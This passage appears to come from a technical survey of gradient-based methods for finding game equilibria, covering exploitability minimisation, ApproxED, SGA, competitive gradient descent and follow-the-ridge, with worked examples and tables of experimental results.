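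The experiments covered three tasks. In contract design, an employer pays two workers according to the outcome, without seeing their effort. In the second task, the generator produces payoffs that lead players to a given pattern of behaviour. In scheduling, the generator sets taxes for players who choose machines for their jobs, so that the last machine finishes sooner. The table compares results under the network's predictions with those under an exact solver. The last column shows results after a local search of 400 or 4,000 trials, starting from the generator's answer.

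| Task | Equilibrium | Network's prediction | Exact solver | Exact, after local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: employer's gain over no contract | correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| | coarse | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Target behaviour: distance from target (0.400 for uniform play) | correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| | coarse | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.028 |
| Scheduling: change in finishing time | correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 | −0.352 |
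| | coarse | −0.211 | −0.050 | −0.077 |

The generator improved on doing nothing in every row, but when checked with the exact solver, the gain from contracts under correlated equilibrium was only a fifth of what was predicted, and the gains in scheduling were about a quarter. Under correlated equilibrium, 48% of the contracts left the employer worse off. The likely cause is that a generator trained against a fixed predictor can find games where the predictor's errors inflate the predicted gain. The paper suggests that retraining the predictor on the generator's own games might help, but does not test this.

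Each generator took between 6 and 15 hours to train on one high-end processor. The computation needed for a forward pass grows in proportion to the number of action combinations, which limits the number of players. The paper contrasts this with implicit methods, which invert a matrix whose size is quadratic in that of the game. However, it does not directly compare its method with implicit or unrolled gradients, so it is unclear how much accuracy the faster derivative loses on games that those methods can also solve.

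## Minimising exploitability with learned best responses

Most of the methods so far use a follower's response to look for a Stackelberg equilibrium, but best responses can also be used to find a Nash equilibrium. Given how much each player could gain by switching to a best response, a program can adjust all the actions together until no gains remain. Finding an equilibrium then means minimising a single function, on which gradient descent with small enough steps cannot cycle.

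### One function for the whole game

Let $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ hold the players' actions, and let $b$ hold one alternative action for each player. The *Nikaido–Isoda function*, which Nikaido and Isoda introduced in 1955, adds up what each player would save by switching alone from $a_i$ to $b_i$:

$$\psi(a,b)=\sum_i\big[f_i(a)-f_i(b_i,a_{-i})\big],\qquad \Phi(a)=\max_b\psi(a,b).$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions. The maximum $\Phi$ is the exploitability, which is never negative because every player can choose not to deviate.

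In the duopoly, what a firm could gain is the squared distance between its quantity and its best response:

$$\Phi=\Big(q_1-\frac{1-q_2}{2}\Big)^2+\Big(q_2-\frac{1-q_1}{2}\Big)^2.$$

At the Stackelberg point $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ the follower is already playing its best response, so the second term is zero. The leader's best response is $\tfrac38$, which is $\tfrac18$ less than its current output, so the exploitability is $(\tfrac18)^2 = \tfrac1{64}$.

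Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian (2025), in *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty*, stress that these gains assume the other players keep their strategies fixed. If each firm produces $\tfrac14$, the two together earn as much as a monopoly. Either could gain $\tfrac1{64}$ by raising its output to $\tfrac38$, so the exploitability is $\tfrac1{32}$. If both did this, each would lose $\tfrac1{32}$.

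Since $\Phi$ is a maximum over $b$, Danskin's formula gives its gradient when the best responses are unique: differentiate $\psi$ with respect to $a$, holding $b$ fixed at the best responses. Their slopes aren't needed. At the Stackelberg point this gradient is $(\tfrac14,\tfrac18)$, so a descent step lowers both quantities, even though firm 2 is already at its best response. A small cut barely lowers firm 2's profit, but it makes a large output more attractive to firm 1, which then has less to gain by cutting back. No self-interested firm would make that cut, so minimising exploitability is a way to compute an equilibrium, not a model of how rivals learn. It also requires every player's cost function.

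### Minima that are not equilibria

Descent can also stop at a local minimum where $\Phi$, the total of the players' possible gains, is still positive. No small joint change in strategies reduces $\Phi$ there, but some player could still gain by switching strategies, so the point is not an equilibrium.

If a game has no equilibrium, every minimum is of this kind. In $f=\sin(x+y)$, player 1 can always bring $f$ down to $-1$ and player 2 can always bring it up to 1, so the exploitability is 2 everywhere and its gradient is zero.

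It can also happen in a game that has an equilibrium, even when each player's cost is convex in its own action. Take the heated rooms with a landlord who charges $p$ per unit of heat. When both settings are above $p$, the exploitability is

$$\Phi=(x-y)^2+p^2.$$

Any pair of equal settings above $p$ is a local minimum with exploitability $p^2$, but the only equilibrium has both heaters off. Simultaneous gradient play finds this equilibrium, but exploitability descent stalls as soon as the two settings are equal.

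### Exact best responses

In a two-player zero-sum game the exploitability splits into two parts:

$$\Phi(x,y)=\max_{y'}f(x,y')-\min_{x'}f(x',y).$$

The first part depends only on $x$ and the second only on $y$, so each player can reduce its own part without coordinating with the other, in effect solving the leader's problem.

*Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that minimises exploitability in card and dice games with hidden information. In every round, the program computes an exact best response to each player's current policy, then takes a gradient step that improves the policy against that response. Fictitious play, an older method, also computes best responses in every round, but it keeps a running average of them, and only the average converges. In exploitability descent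 the policies themselves approach equilibrium, so a neural network can represent them without a record of past play.

For policies stored as tables, Lockhart and colleagues prove that one version of their method produces, within $T$ rounds, a policy whose distance from equilibrium is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. Their experiments used a different version, which has no such bound. On four small games, this version converged about as fast as fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for poker. With neural networks, and with the best settings picked for each game, it found more accurate equilibria than any of the table-based methods in two of the four games. In Leduc poker, which uses six cards, the network reached an exploitability of 0.08 after 100,000 rounds. An earlier neural version of fictitious play needed about a million, but it had to estimate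 its best responses from samples. Computing best responses exactly requires going through the whole game, which is feasible only for small games.

### A single gradient step

Raghunathan, Cherian and Jha (2019), in *Game Theoretic Optimization via Gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda Function*, replace the best response with one gradient step of size $\eta$:

$$V(a)=\sum_i\Big[f_i(a)-f_i\Big(a_i-\eta\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial a_i},\,a_{-i}\Big)\Big].$$

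For small enough $\eta$, this lies between $\tfrac\eta2$ and $\tfrac{3\eta}2$ times the sum of the players' squared gradients. It is therefore zero exactly where every player's own gradient is zero. If each player's cost is convex in their own action, these points are the Nash equilibria.

The game $xy$ shows how the change helps. If the actions are unbounded, each player can gain without limit whenever the other's action is nonzero, so the true exploitability is infinite everywhere except at the origin. The one-step version is $\eta(x^2+y^2)$, and descent on it goes straight to the origin.

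When all costs are quadratic, $V$ is convex even if the costs are not. Minimising it therefore finds the equilibrium of the heated rooms with $a=2$ (in the version without a landlord), to which simultaneous gradient play does not converge. But $V$ is also zero at the origin for $x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2$, where player 2's choice is its worst. For general costs, Raghunathan and colleagues guarantee only that minimisation reaches a stationary point of $V$, where $V$ may be positive.

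A single step usually does not reach the best response, so Danskin's formula does not apply and the program must differentiate through the step. This requires second derivatives, which a difference between two gradients can approximate.

In their tests on $xy$-type games with ten-dimensional data, descent on $V$ converged quickly, while plain gradient steps diverged and extragradient was slow. On quadratic games with non-convex costs, almost all the rival methods diverged and theirs did not. That comparison is harder to interpret because, if a player's cost curves downwards along a direction the player controls, the player can gain without limit and the game has no equilibrium.

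### Actions against alternatives

The definition of exploitability already suggests another approach. Goktas and Greenwald (2022), in *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond*, treat

$$\min_a\max_b\psi(a,b)$$

as a zero-sum game in which one side picks everybody's actions and the other picks everybody's alternatives. Gradient steps on $b$ then take the place of a best-response solver. Their setting also covers limits that the players share, such as the capacity of a network.

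Plain gradient descent-ascent is not enough here. For $xy$, the new objective is $xb_2-yb_1$, which is two copies of the original game, so $x$ circles with $b_2$ and $y$ with $b_1$. The first of Goktas and Greenwald's two algorithms uses extragradient steps instead. If $\psi$ is convex in $a$ and concave in $b$, the exploitability of the average action falls in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps. The duopoly meets this condition. Goktas and Greenwald say that potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's incentives, also meet it, but the heated rooms are a potential game whose $\psi$ is not convex in $a$.

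The second algorithm takes several steps on $b$ for each step on $a$. It subtracts a penalty $\tfrac\alpha2\|a-b\|^2$ from $\psi$, which makes the best alternative unique and the resulting exploitability smooth without changing where the exploitability is zero. The algorithm does not require convexity in $a$, but it is only guaranteed to approach a stationary point.

In one test, two players had different payoffs of the $xy$ type, and a shared constraint linked their actions. A competing penalty-based method failed to converge in 93 of 100 runs. The two new algorithms also failed from some starting points, and needed an average of 11 and 10 random restarts to reach an equilibrium.

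### Learning the best responses

Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, look for a way to keep good alternatives once the program has found them. On $xy$, player 2's best alternative changes sign whenever $x$ does. A program that stores a single $b_2$ has to relearn it each time, and by then $x$ has changed again.

Their first version trains a neural network $B_w$, with weights $w$, that takes all the players' actions as input and outputs an alternative for each player. Actions and weights change together:

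$$\frac{da}{dt}=-\frac{d}{da}\,\psi\big(a,B_w(a)\big),\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\psi\big(a,B_w(a)\big).$$

The first derivative is a total derivative, so it includes a term for how the network's output would change with $a$. As in other zero-sum games, this term matters only while the responses are imperfect.

A network with one weight is enough to see why the cycling stops. Let player 2's alternative be $b_2=wx$. Its part of the objective is then $wx^2$, and

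$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-2wx,\qquad\frac{dw}{dt}=x^2.$$

The weight $w$ can only grow, and once it is positive, $x$ shrinks towards zero without crossing it. From $x=1$ and $w=0$, the quantity $x^2+2w^2$ stays at 1, so $w$ settles at about 0.71 as $x$ vanishes. If $x$ changed sign for some other reason, the response would change sign too, without any relearning. With the partial derivative instead of the total one, $x$ would still converge, but at half the rate for a given $w$. On this game, the stored function stops the cycling, and differentiating through it makes $x$ converge faster. The restarting opponent of Fiez and colleagues also stops the cycling, but it has to work out its reply from scratch every round.

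The second version keeps a list of $m$ candidate alternatives for each player. The actions move to reduce the gains from whichever candidates are currently best:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\sum_i\Big[f_i(a)-\min_jf_i(b_{ij},a_{-i})\Big].$$

On $xy$, one candidate can stay positive and another negative, ready for either sign of $x$. If only the best candidate learned, however, one that always came first would leave the others untrained. The list would then be no better than a single alternative, and Martin and Sandholm saw this happen in some games. They therefore train every candidate and weight its gradient by rank:

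$$\frac{db_{ij}}{dt}=-\frac{r_{ij}}{m}\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial b_{ij}}(b_{ij},a_{-i}),$$

where the rank $r_{ij}$ is $m$ for the best candidate and 1 for the worst. With ten candidates, the best learns at full speed and the worst at a tenth of it. The candidates do not depend on one another, so with enough parallel hardware a round takes about as long as simultaneous gradient play.

### How ApproxED performed

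In the experiments, the response network had one hidden layer of 32 units, and each player's ensemble had ten candidates. Martin and Sandholm ran 64 trials per experiment and did not try to find the best network design. The baselines were about ten gradient methods, including extragradient, the one-step method of Raghunathan and colleagues, the extragradient algorithm of Goktas and Greenwald, and several rules that correct each step with second derivatives.

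Both versions converged fastest on $xy$, rock paper scissors, two-player matching pennies, and Kuhn poker with two or three players. The largest of these, three-player Kuhn poker, has 96 numbers to choose. They also did best in a game where an attacker picks a point in a square and a defender tries to place one or two guards near it. In four small GAN problems, where the data were points arranged in a ring, in a grid, in a spiral or along the edges of a cube, their samples were closest to the data.

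ApproxED differed most clearly from the other methods in two games where it converged and they all diverged. In Shapley's game, two players each pick one of three actions. Player 1 scores by matching player 2, while player 2 scores by picking the next action in the cycle. In equilibrium, both players choose at random, but fictitious play cycles through the actions in longer and longer runs.

In three-player matching pennies, player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Let $s_i$, between $-1$ and 1, measure how far player $i$ favours heads. The equilibrium is $s_1=s_2=s_3=0$. If the players adjust these numbers directly, simultaneous gradient play follows

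$$\frac{ds_1}{dt}=s_2,\qquad\frac{ds_2}{dt}=s_3,\qquad\frac{ds_3}{dt}=-s_1.$$

Almost every solution spirals outwards, growing in proportion to $e^{t/2}$, so smaller steps cannot help here, although they would on $xy$. Near the equilibrium, though, the exploitability is nearly $|s_1|+|s_2|+|s_3|$, and descending it leads towards the equilibrium. Shapley's game has the same kind of outward spiral.

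The failure of the one-step method is more surprising, since Raghunathan and colleagues proved that its $V$ never curves downwards at a stationary point. A likely reason is that the players in the experiments adjusted unconstrained numbers, which a softmax function turned into probabilities. As each player's probability of choosing one action approaches 1, the softmax flattens and the gradient shrinks towards zero. $V$ therefore approaches zero at every combination of pure strategies, whether or not that combination is an equilibrium.

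### What the tests leave open

The value that ApproxED minimises never exceeds the true exploitability, because the learned responses are at best as good as the best responses. A weak response network could therefore make a poor set of actions look hard to exploit. In the *ApproxED* preprint, Martin and Sandholm leave a general convergence proof to future work, but they prove that the actions converge to a Nash equilibrium if exploitability is convex, the step sizes shrink suitably, and the gap between the learned and best responses vanishes fast enough.

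They prove that exploitability is convex in some games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, including games made up of separate two-player contests. The proof does not cover Shapley's game or three-player matching pennies, the two games where ApproxED's advantage was greatest, because their total payoffs are not constant. The experiments also trained the inputs to a softmax, and convexity in the probabilities does not carry over to those inputs. The training also does not guarantee that the shortfall vanishes.

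Scale is a separate problem. When the strategies are neural networks, the response network takes all their weights as input and outputs a new set. With 32 hidden units, it needs about 65 weights for every weight in the strategies, while an ensemble of ten needs ten for each. The largest test was a GAN for handwritten digits whose networks had 256 hidden units, which is small even for that task. Martin and Sandholm suggest giving the response network samples of a player's behaviour instead of its weights. They also left specialised poker algorithms out of their tests. Those algorithms may do better on poker but don't extend easily to continuous actions.

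### A fixed number of actions

Many games with continuous actions have an equilibrium only if players randomise. Suppose player 1 picks $x$ and player 2 picks $y$, both between $-1$ and 1. Player 1's payoff is $(x-y)^2$ and player 2's is $-(x-y)^2$, so player 1 wants to be far from player 2 and player 2 wants to be close. The exploitability of any two fixed numbers is $(1+|y|)^2$, which is at least 1. In equilibrium, player 2 picks 0 and player 1 picks $-1$ or 1 with equal probability.

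The *double oracle* method handles such games by keeping a short list of actions for each player. It solves the small game played with those lists, adds each player's best response in the full game to their list, and repeats. The lists keep growing, and every round requires an exact solution of the small game and a global best response.

*Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024) keeps the lists at a fixed length instead. Each round changes the probabilities to reduce exploitability within the small game, and moves the listed actions along their gradients to make them better responses. The rank-based weights from ApproxED keep all the actions moving. Memory use stays constant, and no step requires a full best response. With one action per player, the method reduces to simultaneous gradient play.

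They ran 16 trials per experiment on games that included auctions and contests over several battlefields, some with payoffs smoothed to remove jumps. In the game above, the method converged once player 1 had at least two actions. With one action per player, it failed to reach low exploitability. Longer lists gave better approximations when the equilibrium spreads over a continuous range, as in an auction where every bidder pays and the equilibrium bids are uniform between 0 and 1. The paper leaves a proof of convergence to future work. Since the listed actions move only by small steps, a player could still have a much better action far from all of them.

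### When costs are uncertain

Marrinan and colleagues return to explicit best responses, but in games where each player's cost is an average over random events that the program can only sample. They use the same kind of penalty as Goktas and Greenwald, so each player has a unique response that changes smoothly enough for Danskin's formula to apply. An inner loop of sampled gradient steps approximates the responses, and an outer loop moves the actions down the gradient of the penalised exploitability.

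With a fixed step size, bringing the average error below $\epsilon$ takes a number of outer-loop steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ and a total number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$. Halving the error therefore takes up to four times as many steps and 16 times as many samples. The error measures distance from a stationary point, which is a Nash equilibrium only if the game meets a further condition. The heated rooms with a landlord satisfy the basic assumptions if the heaters have a maximum setting, but not this further condition. The penalty divides the exploitability $(x-y)^2+p^2$ by $1+\alpha$ wherever both settings are well away from their limits, so it doesn't move the false minima.

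## Second-order corrections to simultaneous play

Minimising exploitability turns a game into a single optimisation problem. A smaller change is to keep the players' simultaneous updates and correct each one with second derivatives. Some corrections stop the players from circling an equilibrium, and others also determine which stationary points can attract them.

### A landscape and a rotation

Let $z=(x,y)$ hold both players' actions, and let $v$ hold each player's partial derivative of its own cost. Like any square matrix, the game Jacobian is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

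$$J=S+A,\qquad S=\tfrac12(J+J^\top),\qquad A=\tfrac12(J-J^\top).$$

Under plain gradient play with very small steps, a displacement $\delta$ from a stationary point changes at the rate $-J\delta$. Since $\delta^\top A\,\delta$ is always zero,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2=-\delta^\top S\,\delta.$$

The symmetric part $S$ moves the players toward the point or away from it, as in gradient descent on a single function, while the antisymmetric part $A$ adds only rotation. In a zero-sum game, $S$ contains the curvature of each player's cost in its own action, and $A$ contains the mixed derivative $f_{xy}$.

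*Differentiable Game Mechanics* studies the two pure cases, though most games mix them. If $A$ is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and simultaneous play is gradient descent on one function. For the duopoly, that function is $q_1^2+q_2^2+q_1q_2-q_1-q_2$. If $S$ is zero everywhere, the game is a *Hamiltonian game*, named after the equations of classical mechanics that conserve energy, and very small plain steps keep $\|v\|^2$ constant. For $f=xy$, this quantity is $x^2+y^2$, and gradient descent on it would take the players straight to the origin.

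### Consensus optimisation

*Consensus optimisation*, which Lars Mescheder and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds that descent to the plain step:

$$z'=z-\eta\,(v+\lambda J^\top v).$$

The extra term is the gradient of $\tfrac12\|v\|^2$, so it needs only one more backward pass and no stored matrix. On $xy$ it equals $\lambda z$, which pulls both players towards the origin, and each step multiplies their distance from it by

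$$\sqrt{(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\eta^2}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, the distance shrinks by about 9% per step.

Consensus optimisation can converge to bad stationary points, because $\|v\|$ is zero at every stationary point. Suppose both players have the cost $-\tfrac\kappa2(x^2+y^2)$, so that the origin is the worst point for both. The corrected direction is $\kappa(\lambda\kappa-1)z$, and for small steps the players converge to the origin whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $1/\kappa$. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* concludes that consensus optimisation works well in two-player zero-sum games but is unsuitable as a general method, because it can fail even at minimising a single function.

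### Symplectic gradient adjustment

Balduzzi and colleagues removed the harmful part of this correction in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*. Their *symplectic gradient adjustment*, or SGA, uses only the antisymmetric part:

$$z'=z-\eta\,(v+\lambda A^\top v).$$

In a potential game the correction is zero, so the players descend as usual. In a Hamiltonian game it equals the consensus correction, so both give the same factor on $xy$. The correction is always perpendicular to $v$. It equals $\tfrac12(J^\top v-Jv)$, which takes about two more backward passes to compute.

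With small enough $\eta$ and $\lambda$, SGA converges locally to any stationary point where $J$ is invertible and $S$ has no negative eigenvalues. In a zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium where $J$ is invertible meets these conditions. If $\lambda$ is also below 4 divided by the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $S$, the corrected step never points in a direction that increases $\|v\|$.

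The sign of $\lambda$ matters too. Near a point where $S$ is negative definite, a positive $\lambda$ can pull the players in. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore give $\lambda$ the sign of

$$\langle v,J^\top v\rangle\,\langle A^\top v,J^\top v\rangle.$$

This turns the step towards stable points and away from unstable ones, and needs no further derivatives.

In one experiment in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, a GAN had to imitate 16 clusters of points. Simultaneous play failed completely, while SGA converged quickly. In another, the data came from a single 75-dimensional Gaussian. A GAN trained with a standard optimiser learned only one eigenvalue of the Gaussian's covariance matrix, but SGA learned approximately all of them.

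SGA, like plain play, cannot reach an equilibrium where $J$ has a negative determinant. The corrected Jacobian at a stationary point is $(I+\lambda A^\top)J$, and the determinant of the first factor is always at least 1, so the correction never changes the sign of $J$'s determinant. If that sign is negative, the corrected Jacobian has at least one negative eigenvalue, and the point repels play at any $\lambda$. This happens in the heated rooms with $a=2$. *A low-rank symplectic gradient adjustment method for computing Nash equilibria* (Vater, Foglia and colleagues, 2025) gives a potential game with the same problem, with costs $x^2+3xy$ and $y^2+3xy$ and a Nash equilibrium at the origin. SGA is identical to plain play in this game, and if the players start at $(\epsilon,-\epsilon)$, every step multiplies their distance from the origin by $1+\eta$.

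### Competitive gradient descent

An ordinary gradient step minimises a linear approximation of the cost plus a penalty for moving far. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, extend this idea to two players. They keep the term through which the players interact, and let the players jump to the Nash equilibrium of the resulting small game. Player 1 chooses its move $\Delta x$ to minimise

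$$\Delta x^\top\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x}+\Delta x^\top\frac{\partial^2f_1}{\partial x\,\partial y}\Delta y+\frac1{2\eta}\|\Delta x\|^2,$$

and player 2 does the same with its own cost. Each player thus steps along its gradient as the other's simultaneous move will have changed it. If $O$ is $J$ with its diagonal blocks set to zero, the joint move is

$$\Delta z=-\eta\,(I+\eta O)^{-1}v.$$

On $xy$ this means $x'=x-\eta y'$ and $y'=y+\eta x'$, so each player responds to the other's new position. Going from the new point back to the old one is a plain gradient step with the direction of rotation reversed. A plain step multiplies the distance from the origin by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so a competitive step divides it by the same factor, and the method converges at every step size.

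The inverse is also the limit of a series that begins $I-\eta O+\eta^2O^2$, in which each added term makes the players anticipate one level further. The first term alone gives plain play, where each player assumes that the other stays put. With the second term, each player anticipates a plain step by the other, which is the starting point for methods that anticipate learning. With the third, each player expects the other to anticipate its plain step too, and so on.

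In zero-sum games, each of these rules can be written as a direction for player 1 to step against. The table gives the leading terms for extragradient, which uses no second derivatives.

| Rule | Player 1 steps against | Factor on $xy$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $f_x$ | $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ |
| Extragradient | $f_x+\eta f_{xy}f_y-\eta f_{xx}f_x$ | $\sqrt{1-\eta^2+\eta^4}$ |
| Consensus | $f_x+\lambda f_{xy}f_y+\lambda f_{xx}f_x$ | $\sqrt{(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\eta^2}$ |
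| SGA | $f_x+\lambda f_{xy}f_y$ | $\sqrt{(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\eta^2}$ |
| Competitive | $(I+\eta^2f_{xy}f_{yx})^{-1}(f_x+\eta f_{xy}f_y)$ | $1/\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ |

Every correction contains $f_{xy}f_y$. Schäfer and Anandkumar interpret this term either as player 1 anticipating a plain gradient step by player 2 or as player 1 moving to where player 2's gradient is smaller. The term $f_{xx}f_x$ involves only player 1's own curvature, and in consensus optimisation it attracts the iterates to bad points.

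Schäfer and Anandkumar tested how the rules cope with stronger interaction, using $f=\alpha xy$ with $\eta=0.2$ and $\lambda=1$. The factors for their settings are:

| Rule | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=3$ | $\alpha=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.56 |
| Extragradient | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.28 |
| Consensus and SGA | 0.82 | 1.00 | 6.32 |
| Competitive | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Consensus optimisation and SGA are fastest when the interaction is weak. At $\alpha=3$ their factor is exactly 1, which explains why both oscillated wildly in the test without converging. At $\alpha=6$ only competitive gradient descent converged.

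For zero-sum games, competitive gradient descent has been proved to converge exponentially near a stationary point if the players' own curvatures are favourable and no larger than $1/(18\eta)$. The proof sets no limit on the strength of the interaction, and a stronger interaction only speeds up convergence. Guarantees for the other rules require smaller steps as the interaction grows.

Each step requires solving a linear system. In a zero-sum game, conjugate gradient can do this with Hessian-vector products, and only one player's system needs solving because the other's reply then follows directly. Few iterations are needed when the interaction between the players is weak. Martin and Sandholm still consider the solve prohibitive for players with very many parameters, both in this method and in a later version for more than two players.

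In a small GAN with two clusters of data, competitive gradient descent found both clusters at every step size Schäfer and Anandkumar tried between 0.005 and 0.4. SGA, consensus optimisation and an optimistic method all diverged after some cycling. On a covariance-estimation problem, competitive gradient descent converged about as fast as the others at equal step sizes. Because it tolerated larger steps, its best run needed less than half as many model evaluations as the other methods' best runs, even counting those used by its inner solver.

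The rule can still diverge when the step size is too large for a player's own curvature. In $f=\alpha(x^2-y^2)$ the players do not interact, so the rule reduces to plain simultaneous play. With $\eta=0.2$ and $\alpha=6$, every step multiplies both actions by $-1.4$. Schäfer and Anandkumar write that they never saw their method diverge, but it diverges in this example, which is one of their own tests.

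### Making only local minimax points attract

Players can stop rotating and still settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. In the earlier example $f=x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2$, SGA and consensus optimisation settle at player 2's worst choice for every positive $\lambda$ if the steps are small, just as plain play does. Competitive gradient descent settles there at every step size.

Wang, Zhang and Ba address this in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* (2019) for zero-sum games with a leader and a follower. The follower's best responses form a ridge in the landscape of $f$, and the leader's step takes the players off it. Their method, *follow-the-ridge*, leaves the leader's step alone and adds a compensating move to the follower's:

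$$x'=x-\eta_1f_x,\qquad y'=y+\eta_2f_y+\eta_1f_{yy}^{-1}f_{yx}f_x.$$

The last term is the slope of the best response, $-f_{yy}^{-1}f_{yx}$, times the leader's move. This term and the leader's step together move the players parallel to the ridge, and the follower's own gradient step moves them back to it.

For $f=-x^2+2xy-\tfrac12y^2$, the ridge is $y=2x$. Let $e=y-2x$ be the follower's distance from its best response. If the follower learns $\tau$ times as fast as the leader, then for small steps

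$$\frac{de}{dt}=-\tau e,\qquad\frac{dx}{dt}=-2x-2e.$$

The error $e$ shrinks to zero whatever the leader does, and $x$ then converges to zero too. The eigenvalues are 2 and $\tau$, the same as for the implicit gradient, although that method changes the leader's step and this one changes the follower's. In general, they are the eigenvalues of the leader's total curvature and the follower's own curvature. So with small enough steps, a point that passes or clearly fails the second-derivative test attracts play exactly when it is a local minimax point, even if the follower is not much faster than the leader.

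All the eigenvalues are real, so the players do not circle near the point. *On Solving Local Minimax Optimization*, a talk on the method, adds that the method works with preconditioning and positive momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* gives a version designed to find local Stackelberg equilibria in games that are not zero-sum. The leader in this version has to follow the total derivative, because the partial derivative is generally not zero at such an equilibrium.

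Like the implicit gradient, the method requires solving a linear system in $f_{yy}$ at every step, so it is undefined for $f(x,y) = xy$, where $f_{yy} = 0$. If the follower's curvature is close to zero in some direction but not exactly zero, convergence is slow, and replacing the follower's gradient step with a Newton step can help.

### Making only local Nash equilibria attract

Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry set a different target in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (2019). Their *local symplectic surgery* is designed so that only local Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game attract play. In the idealised form that Martin and Sandholm give, the update is

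$$z'=z-\eta\,(v+J^\top J^{-1}v).$$

Near a stationary point, $v$ is approximately $J\delta$, so the bracket becomes $(J+J^\top)\delta=2S\delta$, and the antisymmetric part of $J$, which causes the rotation, cancels. In a zero-sum game, the blocks of $S$ are the players' own curvatures, which are all positive exactly when the point passes the Nash test.

Solving for $J^{-1}v$ at every step takes a lot of computation, so Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry run a second process alongside the game that gradually improves an approximation to it. In a small GAN, their method reached a suitable solution in about as many steps as simultaneous gradient play. On $xy$ the idealised rule leaves the players where they start, because $J^\top=-J$ and the correction cancels the gradient, making the factor 1. *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) presents another method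 that converges only to local Nash equilibria. Near the solution, its error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

Outside zero-sum games, surgery can miss Nash equilibria, because $S$ also contains interaction terms. Bao and Zhang (2023), in *Finding and Only Finding Differential Nash Equilibria*, remove this restriction by letting both players act as followers. In their *double follow-the-ridge*, each player takes its own gradient step and adds the slope of its best response times the other's move. Since each move depends on the other, the players solve for both together. With $D$ the diagonal blocks of $J$, the result is

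$$\Delta z=-\eta J^{-1}D\,v.$$

Without $D$, this would be Newton's method for $v=0$, which is attracted to every stationary point with an invertible $J$, including the players' worst choices. With $D$, a small displacement $\delta$ from a stationary point changes at the rate $-J^{-1}DJ\delta$. The matrix $J^{-1}DJ$ has the same eigenvalues as $D$, which are the curvatures of each player's objective in that player's own variables. The point attracts nearby play exactly when all of these are positive, which is the condition for a differential Nash equilibrium.

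Bao and Zhang describe this as the first such guarantee for general two-player games, and show that a family of related rules has the same guarantee. They tested the method on simple games and small GANs. The slopes do not exist for $xy$, and every step requires solving a linear system with the full, non-symmetric $J$.

Three earlier examples show how much the choice of rule matters. The table shows whether the origin attracts play under each rule when learning rates are equal. Steps are small except where the table gives a value of $\eta$.

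| Rule | $-x^2+2xy-\tfrac12y^2$ (local minimax, not Nash) | $x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2$ (neither) | Heated rooms, $a=2$ (Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | no | yes | no |
| Consensus | if $\lambda>\tfrac1{13}$ | yes | if $\lambda>2.41$ |
| SGA | if $\lambda>\tfrac18$ | yes | no |
| Competitive | if $\eta>\tfrac16$ | yes | if $\eta>0.83$ |
| Follow-the-ridge, player 1 leading | yes | no | no |
| Local symplectic surgery | no | no | no |
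| Double follow-the-ridge | no | no | yes |

Only the last three rules reject the middle game. Whether reaching the origin counts as a success in the heated rooms depends on whether Nash equilibria are the right goal, which was disputed earlier.

### Estimating the correction from past steps

Vater and colleagues try to make SGA cheaper by estimating the mixed derivatives from gradients that the players have already computed. Their low-rank SGA keeps an estimate $M$ of the game Jacobian. After each step $\Delta z$, it compares the actual change in the gradients, $\Delta v$, with the change that $M$ predicts, and corrects $M$ along that one direction:

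$$M'=M+\frac{(\Delta v-M\Delta z)\,\Delta z^\top}{\|\Delta z\|^2}.$$

The off-diagonal blocks of $M$ then supply the antisymmetric correction. Vater and colleagues prove local linear convergence when $S$ is positive definite, the players start close to the equilibrium, and the first estimate is accurate enough.

In their first test, each player controlled one number, and the game had two local Nash equilibria. Low-rank SGA reached an equilibrium from all four starting points, but for two of them, the equilibrium it reached depended on whether the initial $M$ was random or exact. Extragradient failed at the shared step size but succeeded with steps one-fifth as large.

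The second test had a known equilibrium and up to 100 numbers per player. The table shows results for the largest version, started at a distance of 3 per player and averaged over five random games. The competitive method here is the version without the inverse. The last column is the reported number of iterations multiplied by the time per iteration.

| Rule | Iterations | Milliseconds per iteration | Total milliseconds |
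|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank SGA | 160 | 0.097 | 15.6 |
| Exact SGA | 201 | 0.072 | 14.4 |
| Competitive, first-order form | 190 | 0.062 | 11.8 |
| Extragradient | 214 | 0.035 | 7.5 |
| Plain | 194 | 0.020 | 3.9 |

Low-rank SGA took the fewest iterations but the most time, four times as long as plain simultaneous play. The players' own curvatures dominate this game, so SGA has little rotation to correct.

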